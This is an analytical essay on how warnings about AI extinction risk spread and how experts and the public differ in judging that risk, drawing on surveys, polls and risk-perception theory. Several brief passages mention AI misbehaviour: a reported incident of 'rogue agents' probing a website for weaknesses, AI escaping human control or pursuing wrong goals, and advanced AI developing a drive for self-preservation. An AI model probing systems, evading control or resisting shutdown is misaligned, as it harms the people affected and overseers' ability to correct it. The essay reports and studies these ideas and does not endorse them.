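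Kasperson and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote in 1988 that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, because public responses help determine how much harm an event does. For example, a nuclear accident that kills nobody can still bankrupt a company. But they also set out to explain why people react strongly to "relatively minor" risks, and calling a risk minor depends on somebody's estimate of it. Busby and Duckett later proposed giving up that baseline and studying how each group comes to see another group's response as exaggerated or complacent. This avoids the objection, but then researchers can't use SARF to judge whether the public is too worried.

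The problem is especially serious for AI, because experts do not agree on a risk estimate against which to compare the public's perception. Researchers can still use SARF more narrowly, comparing the message a station received with the one it passed on to describe what was added or dropped. They can do this without knowing how large the risk is.

Critics also complain that SARF predicts very little. Researchers can describe an outcry as amplification and silence as attenuation, so no public reaction would prove SARF wrong. Bryce and colleagues note that researchers still lack clear criteria for when amplification has occurred. In 2022, Kasperson and colleagues replied that SARF is a framework and not a predictive theory. They think its value lies in organising evidence and suggesting testable hypotheses.

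That is a reasonable defence, but it means SARF can't forecast whether a warning about AI will cause a panic, a new law or nothing. Someone about to publish such a warning can still use SARF as a checklist of the people who might change the message.

### How extinction entered the conversation on Twitter

AI became associated with human extinction through public statements by experts, without any AI disaster, whereas nuclear power acquired its reputation partly through accidents. Two researchers in Brazil used the social amplification of risk framework (SARF) to study Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that posts linking AI with risk were mostly about existential risk, which became a popular subject after the last quarter of 2014. In December 2014, the BBC reported a warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI could end mankind.

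The statements had secondary effects, much as an accident might have. The researchers point to new companies and institutes and a White House initiative on AI policy. But the statements' signal value came from the speakers' reputations, so the public had little to judge them by except who was speaking.

Twitter users weren't typical of the public, and the idea spread much more slowly outside the platform. YouGov (2023) reports that in 2016 only 5% of Britons picked robots or AI when asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2023, after six years of tracking, YouGov found a sudden rise of ten points. By then ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and senior figures in the field had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These came so close together that it's impossible to tell from YouGov's figures whether ChatGPT or the statement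 had more effect.

### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, warned that AI was entering a frightening phase that would be hard to control. A few days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported the warning. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted all three.

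| | Outcome | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI could kill everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | AI could kill everyone | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad | Possibly in the next few years | None given |

Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, whereas Coxon and Marks described what people who build AI believe. Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

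Journalists then filtered these statements. VandeHei and Allen's opening sentence said the three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was Coxon's deadline, while Hubinger's ran until 2036. The headline also left out the probability, so people who read no further would not have learned that even Hubinger's figure was consistent with humanity being much more likely to survive than not. But the article quoted the researchers at length, and it said that nobody was describing an immediate threat and that the warnings could not be verified. Readers could come away with a stronger or weaker message than the researchers had sent, depending on where they stopped reading.

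The news site Semafor instead emphasised Coxon's charge that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it considered itself the only responsible company (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Readers of that article learned about a dispute over a company's behaviour as well as a danger.

Coxon's resignation matches the example of high signal value that Kasperson and colleagues gave in 1988, but its message was less simple. The industry's leaders had been talking about the danger in public, so a resignation could hardly expose it. Coxon claimed that they were more frightened than they admitted. Hubinger replied that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. People who believed Hubinger might think better of the company's motives and worse of its control over the risk.

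Social media also changed the order in which people heard the news. In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues could treat newspapers and television as the main stations relaying information between experts and the public. On X, Coxon reached readers directly, colleagues added their support the same night, and journalists reported the exchange the next morning. Anyone who shared the posts also became a station. The posts may not have changed many minds, however. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that a message can spread further on social media without amplifying the risk.

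The political response was mostly argument. Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development. President Trump played down the danger and opposed a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Republicans and Democrats were debating how to combine safeguards with competition against China. In SARF's terms, the warnings were now high in volume, dramatic and publicly disputed, all of which should increase concern.

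### Whether opinion moved

A warning can change how much people think about a danger without changing how likely or serious they believe it to be. For example, it may only remind someone who has always thought AI might end humanity. Pollsters would have to find more people naming AI as a top issue or saying they have heard a lot about it to show that attention had changed, but they could only show a change in belief by asking the same question about the danger before and after the warnings.

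Several pollsters questioned Americans in the weeks that followed. The Express Tribune reported an online poll of 2,064 adults that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* appeared on 18 September, and Quinnipiac published its results on 30 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

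| Pollster | Date | What the poll asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | Conducted 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Whether future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
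| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

These results show widespread concern, but high concern after a warning does not show that the warning increased it. The question about daily life allows the clearest comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll describes the 53% who expected more harm than good as little changed from 55% in March, and a two-point fall could easily be chance.

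The stable figure suggests only that the warnings did not worsen people's general view of AI. It does not show that they had no effect, because the question is about day-to-day life, which Coxon and Hubinger were not talking about. Someone who uses AI to plan meals and expects it to be helpful tomorrow could have decided in September that it could kill everyone within ten years, and still have given the same answer about daily life in both polls.

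Public views of AI were worsening before anyone at Anthropic resigned. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac's figure in March was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened, most sharply among young adults, after two years of improvement. Someone who saw only the September polls might attribute to Coxon a trend that was more than a year old.

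Differences in wording make it even harder to find a change in beliefs about extinction. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports a 2025 survey in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In The Argument's poll, about three months before the warnings, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely. In Politico's September poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Because the surveys asked different questions, these figures don't show that fear halved and then more than doubled. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably call that a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely. They would be among the 63% but not the 27%, without having changed their mind.

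British polling has a similar difficulty. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings. But in December 2025, YouGov had already found 75% of Britons concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. The total had limited room to rise, so the share who are "very concerned" would be a better measure of any effect.

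Even a clear rise in fear would not prove that the researchers' statements caused it. In mid-September, The Express Tribune also ran the headline "OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack". Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. People who became more afraid that month may have been reacting to the reported incident, the resignation or both. In 2014, experts' statements could dominate the discussion because there were no incidents of this kind.

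In Politico's September poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 52% were more concerned that people would use AI to harm humanity, and 33% that AI agents would do so on their own. Many Americans therefore seem to accept that AI is dangerous but worry most about the people who use it.

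They also wanted the government to act. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. These answers don't show whether the warnings made AI a top issue for more voters than the 6% who had named it in The Argument's poll. The quickest way to find out would be to ask that poll's question again.

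A survey that returns to the same people would be better still. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) runs a panel that asks Americans how much they have heard about AI. It surveyed the panel in February and March and again in June and July. If the panel also answered the same question about extinction before and after September, researchers could check whether the people who heard more about AI were the ones who changed their minds. For now, it is reasonable to think that the warnings drew attention to the danger, but the evidence that they changed many people's beliefs is weak.

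### Signals that weaken on the way

Some events in September probably muted the warnings. Trump's dismissal gave his supporters a reason to ignore them, although 60% of Trump voters in Politico's poll still saw at least a moderate risk. The approaching midterm elections also competed with the warnings for news coverage, as COVID-19 had done with other risks. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had taken a prominent role in major races, so voters could hear a lot about AI in the campaigns that autumn but learn mainly about data centres.

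A message can also lose force before any journalist or politician hears it. Kasperson and colleagues give an example from 1984, when the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency knew that emissions from leaded petrol also exposed people to the chemical, but it concentrated on food and water because the public was anxious about them. As a result, the public heard from the start about contamination in food and water but not in the air.

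Coxon described something similar at AI companies, writing that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, the public hears a weakened version of their views, and news stories that seem sensational may partly restore what they left out.

Some evidence supports this. Marks said that concern increased with seniority, and VandeHei and Allen had been speaking for months to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded more and more frightened. But what people say in private is not necessarily more accurate. Colleagues who share a worry can amplify it among themselves. Someone may say "we're all going to die" after a bad day at work, then give a reporter the lower estimate they would defend on reflection. Coxon may sometimes have mistaken such a considered estimate for softening.

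People also have understandable reasons for softening their words, since a researcher who sounds hysterical may lose the attention of the officials they hope to persuade. But if the public later discovers the difference between their private and public views, it may conclude that the industry was hiding the risk, which is the message Kasperson and colleagues expected people to take from a resignation. An anonymous survey of staff at the main AI companies could show how large the difference is if it asked for the probability of extinction by a fixed date and the companies' leaders answered the same question in public.

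## Where experts and the public differ on AI risk

Journalists and pollsters often compare the views of "AI experts" with those of the public, but researchers have applied that label to at least five kinds of people, who may not share a view. Academic AI researchers mostly publish papers about making AI systems work better. Safety researchers study how these systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Staff at AI companies see new models before the public does, but their pay depends on the success of those models. Forecasters, including superforecasters, may know little about how AI works but are practised at estimating probabilities. Economists and other social scientists study what happens when people adopt a technology.

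These groups of experts overlap. Evan Hubinger, for example, is a safety researcher who works at Anthropic. But the groups answer so differently that experts look less worried than the public in some surveys and more worried in others.

### 119 academics and 1,100 Germans

The most detailed comparison, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), used academic researchers as the experts. Each participant rated 15 short scenarios, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was good or bad overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the six-point scales to run from −100 to +100.

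| Average rating | Academic experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risky for me personally | 19 | 35 |
| Useful | 15 | −5 |
| Good overall | −4 | −20 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, but the differences were small. The two groups were less than half a step apart on risk, where one step on the original scale equals 40 points. Both rated the risk above the midpoint, and neither thought the scenarios were good on balance.

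Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the participants answered in early 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a wave of news coverage. The data were therefore about three years old when the final version of the study, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), came out.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much weight each group gave to risk. They fitted an equation that predicts a person's overall opinion $V$ from that person's average ratings of risk $R$ and benefit $B$, with all three on a scale from −1 to +1:

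$$V_{\text{experts}} = -0.101 - 0.195R + 0.623B$$

$$V_{\text{public}} = -0.036 - 0.361R + 0.703B$$

Benefits counted about three times as much as risks for the experts, and about twice as much for the public. One might conclude that experts like AI better because they care less about risk. But if we put the public's average ratings into the experts' equation, we get

$$-0.101 - 0.195 \times 0.347 + 0.623 \times (-0.052) \approx -0.20$$

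which is the public's own average opinion. So the experts would probably have disliked the scenarios just as much if they had expected the same risks and benefits. The different weights matter more for people who think AI extremely risky, and whether either group weighs risk correctly is partly a question of values.

In both groups, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, as the affect heuristic predicts, but the correlation was weaker among experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). Among people who thought AI was dangerous, experts were therefore more likely than the public to also think it useful. This fits the idea that experts rely less on a general feeling about AI, although the survey did not measure feelings separately.

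### Who expects AI to destroy humanity

The two groups differed most about the likelihood of the worst outcomes.

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 |

Both the public and the experts thought extinction unlikely, but the experts thought it much more unlikely. Careless answers may explain some of this difference. The public gave "AI destroys humanity" an average usefulness rating of −29, or nearly 3 on the original scale from 1 to 6. Hardly anyone can think human extinction that useful, so some participants probably answered at random or avoided the ends of the scale. Such answers pull every average towards zero, which makes unlikely events seem more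 likely than attentive participants rated them. But they can't push an average past zero, so they don't explain why the public, on average, expected people to lose control of AI.

The experts' low estimate doesn't mean that they cared less about extinction. They rated it −81 overall, while the public rated it −43.

The expert figures are also uncertain. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, and only about 25 experts rated any one scenario. Brauner and colleagues recruited a convenience sample through their own academic contacts and public email addresses, and asked those experts to pass the invitation on, so nobody can know how well the sample represents AI researchers in general. Seventy-seven of the experts were from Germany, and 62 described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge, not as experts.

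### What Pew found in America

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, found bigger gaps on some questions and none on others. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in 2024. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

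| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
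| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

Experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI as a whole, but they worried just as much about false information and bias. They were almost as likely to fear that regulation would be too weak, and most of them wanted AI regulated.

The wording of a question can even reverse the gap between experts and the public. In the German survey, experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs. In Pew's survey, experts were much less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs. Both groups of experts could hold the same view, because AI can destroy many jobs while employers create others.

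### Experts, or mostly men?

In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and some were small. *Rating the Risks*, for example, included only 15 experts. Later studies often compared experts and laypeople who also differed in sex, education or other characteristics that affect how people see risk.

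The same problem arises with AI. In the German study, 93 of the 119 experts were men and their median age was about 37, while the public sample was roughly half women and had a median age of 51. The main comparison does not adjust for either difference.

Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among the public, the figures were 22% of men and 12% of women. If half the experts had been women, and men and women had answered at the same rates as in the survey, about 50% of experts would have been positive instead of 56%. The smaller share of women among the experts therefore explains roughly 6 of the 39 points between experts and the public. Age, income and education may explain more, but their effects would have to be very large to close the gap. Rowe and Wright were right to distrust the older evidence, but the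 gap in general optimism about AI is probably real.

### When experts expect more harm

Experts can be hopeful about AI and still expect it to cause disasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, introduced monthly surveys about AI for experts, superforecasters and the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people from industry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's results from May and June 2026, when participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

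The public may expect fewer disasters partly because it expects less from AI in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from a month earlier, in which the panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Someone who thinks AI will stay fairly weak has less reason to expect cures for diseases or attacks on power grids.

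The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average rose less, from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap widened slightly.

The same survey asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years, much as Pew had done.

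| Expect a positive effect | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | 56% | – | 17% |
| LEAP, 2026 | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The experts in the two surveys gave almost the same answer, but the public in LEAP was far more positive than the public in the other survey. Polls over those two years mostly showed Americans becoming more worried about AI, so a change of opinion probably doesn't explain the gap. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had been unusually engaged in earlier research. Weighting them to match the population can't make them typical in every way, so the label "the public" can be as misleading as "experts".

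The superforecasters were the group most optimistic about AI overall and the most likely to expect a major disaster. These views are compatible, because a technology can do far more good than harm and still cause an accident that kills 50 people.

### Why one panel's 21% is another's 1%

LEAP's experts gave much lower figures for a much larger catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Their answers depended on how fast AI improves up to 2030.

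| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Specialists in AI risk gave far higher figures for what looks like the same thing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The specialists estimated that, without new precautions by governments and companies, 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Their estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% for AI that pursues the wrong goals, falling to 9% if organisations took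 practical, affordable precautions.

Headlines could report the Delphi result as "experts see a one in five chance of catastrophe by 2030" and the LEAP result as a chance of one in a hundred or less. The two panels were answering different questions, but most readers would conclude that one panel must be badly wrong. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that ruined several banks without killing anyone would qualify. In LEAP, it meant more than 800 million deaths.

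The two panels also summarised their answers differently. LEAP reported medians, while the Delphi study reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine people say 1% and one says 80%, the median is 1% but the mean is 8.9%.

The Delphi panel was probably more worried than most AI researchers. Some members had nominated themselves, and members estimated only the risks in their own areas of expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both factors could have raised the estimates. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

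The forecasts of human extinction from AI that Hilliard and colleagues cite, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from experts, came from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate. Their record so far therefore gives little reason to prefer one estimate of extinction to the other.

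### How far experts disagree with one another

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreements about existential risk from AI. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field asked 111 people with experience or graduate training in AI to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, "AGI" meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

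| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, but safety researchers answered very differently from both. On whether the risks are overstated, safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 steps on a five-step scale. The German academics and the German public had differed by less than half a step on a six-step scale. The questions were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that two AI researchers can disagree more sharply than an average researcher and an average member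 of the public.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. One group saw future AI as a tool, without goals of its own, that its owners could switch off. The other expected advanced AI to behave like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. People who disagree about what kind of thing AI will be will naturally disagree about the danger. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought those risks were overstated.

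### Does the public know too little?

According to the *knowledge-deficit* explanation, people fear a technology because they don't understand it, and teaching them about it would reduce their fear. This may be the explanation engineers give most often. If it were right, concern about AI should fall steadily as knowledge rises.

Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Crockett and others in which computer science students differed clearly from the general public in how much they trusted AI and how risky they thought it was. But students who choose computer science may have liked computers to begin with, so their training may not explain the difference.

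Other evidence links greater knowledge to greater perceived risk. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. Tanibe found a similar link between scientific knowledge and perceived risk in Japan.

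Li and colleagues also found that people can miss risks when they lack the knowledge to recognise them. They showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants widely recognised failures they could see in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed failures that began earlier, when a company designed the system or collected its data. Teaching participants more about how companies build AI would probably make them worry about more risks.

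Among experts, the effect of knowledge on concern seems to depend on the subject. Field asked respondents about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. It is one of the main arguments for expecting a loss of control, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, though the most concerned knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

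### Who has heard the arguments

Another explanation, suggested by Field's results, is that some experts are calm because they haven't heard the arguments for worrying. Estimates of the risk rose during the Harvard event, so hearing the arguments may well change minds.

But concern can also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it. The survey included at most ten safety researchers, mainly from a fellowship to which Field also belonged. Some people also know the arguments well and reject them. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher whom Field cites as a sceptic, has debated them in public for years and still puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero.

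Unequal exposure to arguments about AI risk also does little to explain the German results. Few members of the public are likely to have read more about instrumental convergence than academic AI researchers, yet the public was more inclined to expect a loss of control. Films and news stories may have given people the conclusion without the technical argument. If so, the public and the safety community hold similar beliefs for different reasons, and an objection that persuades one group may not persuade the other.

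### What people rated when they rated risk

A "risk" rating can reflect how likely an outcome seems or how bad it would be. In the German survey, the public rated the personal risk of "AI destroys humanity" at 42 and that of "AI supervises our private life" at 67. Experts rated them at 31 and 65. Anyone imagining both outcomes should find extinction worse, so many participants must have rated its risk lower because they thought it unlikely. Others may have rated how bad it would be. The gap in perceived risk is therefore partly a gap in perceived likelihood, and the survey can't completely separate the two.

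For some scenarios, differences in expected likelihood clearly do not explain the disagreement. Both groups expected self-driving cars, but the public rated their risk at 36 and the experts at −11. The experts were more confident than the public that AI would destroy many jobs, yet they rated this outcome as roughly neutral (3), while the public rated it as bad (−34). Giving the public better forecasts would not close that gap, because the public's forecast was already similar to the experts'. The experts may have been thinking of tedious work that nobody would miss, or may have expected to keep their own jobs.

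### Trust, careers and choosing to answer

Trust in government explains little of the gap between experts and the public. In Pew's survey, 62% of the public and 53% of experts lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. That 9-point difference is much smaller than the 39-point difference on whether AI will be good for the country.

Trust in companies may explain more, at least among experts. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Company employees may know about precautions that outsiders can't see, or they may not want to think badly of their employer.

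Career interest could also explain why experts are so hopeful. They earn their living from AI, and three-quarters of Pew's experts expected it to benefit them personally. They may be right. A machine-learning researcher and an illustrator can agree about everything AI will do and still give opposite answers when asked if it will benefit them.

But career interest can't be the whole explanation. Most superforecasters don't work in AI, yet those surveyed by LEAP were more optimistic than the experts about AI's overall effect. Career interest also doesn't always encourage optimism, since safety researchers would have trouble raising money if everyone thought AI was safe.

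People who find AI exciting are also more likely to study it, and those who find it terrifying are more likely to study its safety, so the two groups may have disagreed before they learned anything about the subject. To find out, researchers would have to survey students before they specialise and follow them for years.

Finally, people choose whether to answer a survey. Only about 10% of those whom Field invited did so. The effect can be large, as an older survey shows. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, coverage that Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised. According to Field, roughly 40% of the respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Suppose that researchers who held this view were three times as likely to answer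 as those who didn't. If $x$ is their true share of all researchers, then

$$\frac{3x}{3x + (1 - x)} = 0.40$$

and $x$ is about 18%. If they were only a third as likely to answer, perhaps because worried people were tired of such surveys, the true share would be about 67%. Surveying more people in the same way would not narrow this range. Researchers would need to pursue a random sample of those who ignored the invitation, perhaps by paying them, and check whether their answers differed.

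## Which public judgments are errors and which are values

A survey can show that experts and the public disagree about AI without showing that either group is mistaken. Someone who rates a hazard riskier than experts do may have the facts wrong, or may know the facts and care about something the experts left out. Better information would help only if they have the facts wrong.

The difference also affects how governments spend money. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes a comparison that the US Environmental Protection Agency made in the late 1980s. The public's five greatest health concerns included radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents, polluted waterways and hazardous waste sites. The agency's experts thought none of these deserved high concern. They were far more worried about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, which the public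 ranked last. The agency noted that its budget and policies seemed to follow the public's ranking. If the public was simply wrong, the government was neglecting radon to clean up less dangerous things.

### Richer judgments or plain mistakes

Slovic thinks laypeople often have good reasons for disagreeing with experts. In Slovic's account, experts count expected deaths, while laypeople also care whether a risk is dreaded, involuntary, uncontrollable, new, unfairly distributed, potentially catastrophic or a threat to future generations. In a passage Sunstein quotes, Slovic says the public's idea of risk is "much richer than that of experts". Slovic calls the two ways of thinking "rival rationalities" and wants each side to respect the other's intelligence.

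Sunstein replies that the questionnaires can't establish this. The researchers chose the qualities, so the ratings don't show what people had in mind when they called a hazard risky. Someone who wrongly believes that pesticides kill huge numbers of people may also rate them as dreaded and uncontrollable. The qualities also don't explain some of Slovic's results. Out of 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth and marijuana 85th, though people choose to use both. Sunstein suggests that people simply thought smoking did far more harm.

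In Slovic's studies, people overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein therefore proposes checking whether such estimates explain how people rate risks. The data from *Rating the Risks* already allowed this check, and the result for nuclear power goes against Sunstein. League of Women Voters members and students expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an ordinary year than any other hazard on the list, yet ranked it the riskiest. They were probably thinking of a disaster. Special concern about disasters is a value, but the belief that a reactor accident could kill 100,000 people is a factual claim about reactors.

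Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, also disputes the idea that laypeople simply have a richer view. Margolis thinks they often notice a hazard's dangers and overlook its benefits, or the reverse. Sunstein repeats Margolis's example of New York parents who demanded that asbestos be removed from schools, although experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed schools for weeks, parents turned against it. They evidently hadn't considered the closures when they first demanded removal, but that doesn't show that they had misjudged the danger of asbestos.

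In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue that Sunstein overlooks culture. In their view, public fears express ideas about what a good society looks like, so an expert agency that follows only cost-benefit analysis overrides some of those ideals as well as correcting mistakes. Slovic helped write this criticism, but it also complicates the picture of a single public with a richer idea of risk. If egalitarians and individualists fear different things, a government can't respect "the public's values" without deciding what to do when those values conflict.

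Sunstein (2006) answers in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition is a product of people's limited reasoning, not an alternative explanation for their fears. People pick up fears from those around them, and a whole group can be wrong together. Kahan and Slovic (2006) reply in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that people with a real commitment to democracy cannot simply dismiss popular fears in this way.

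Both sides can be right about different parts of one person's opinion. Suppose someone dislikes large technology companies, wants to limit their power, and believes that AI will probably kill everyone. No forecast can refute the wish to limit the companies' power, and a democratic government should take it into account. But whether AI will probably kill everyone doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the companies. If the person believes it because they dislike the companies, their belief adds no evidence that extinction is likely.

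Correcting the public also requires a reliable standard. *Risk and Reason*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of another book by Sunstein, points out that he must show both that the public is wrong and that cost-benefit experts are right. That is especially difficult for catastrophic AI risk, where experts' estimates range from effectively zero to well above 10%.

### Which qualities survive reflection

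Sunstein and Slovic disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Sunstein calls experts "genuinely obtuse" if they consider only the number of lives at stake, and he wants policy to account for the values people still hold after reflection.

Applying that test requires separating two ways a quality of a hazard can matter. It may affect how likely or how large the harm is, in which case it belongs in the estimate of expected deaths. Or it may be a reason to care more about a harm of a given probability and size. Someone who raises the estimate because a hazard is hard to control, then gives the result extra weight for the same reason, may be counting one fact twice.

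*Consent* affects who has a right to complain about a risk, even though it doesn't change anyone's chance of dying. A climber has accepted the danger of falling, but a family living beside a chemical plant may never have accepted the danger of a leak. Sunstein argues that voluntariness is a matter of degree, which depends on whether people know about a risk and how hard it would be to avoid. By this standard, an AI catastrophe that could kill everyone is about as involuntary as a risk can be, because nobody could escape it by moving or changing jobs.

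Still, lack of consent can't be an absolute veto, since every driver imposes a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it. The hard question is how much weight it deserves. Starr's disputed factor of 1,000 would give it enormous weight, while the Environmental Protection Agency, in a side calculation for its arsenic rules, added only 7% to the value of the risk because it was involuntary and uncontrollable.

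*Personal control* often reduces the danger. A careful driver is less likely to crash, so a good estimate of that driver's risk is already lower. *Institutional control* can matter even when nobody dies. If machines that no one could overrule ran the world and kept everyone alive, people who wanted to govern themselves would still have lost something important that a count of deaths would not include.

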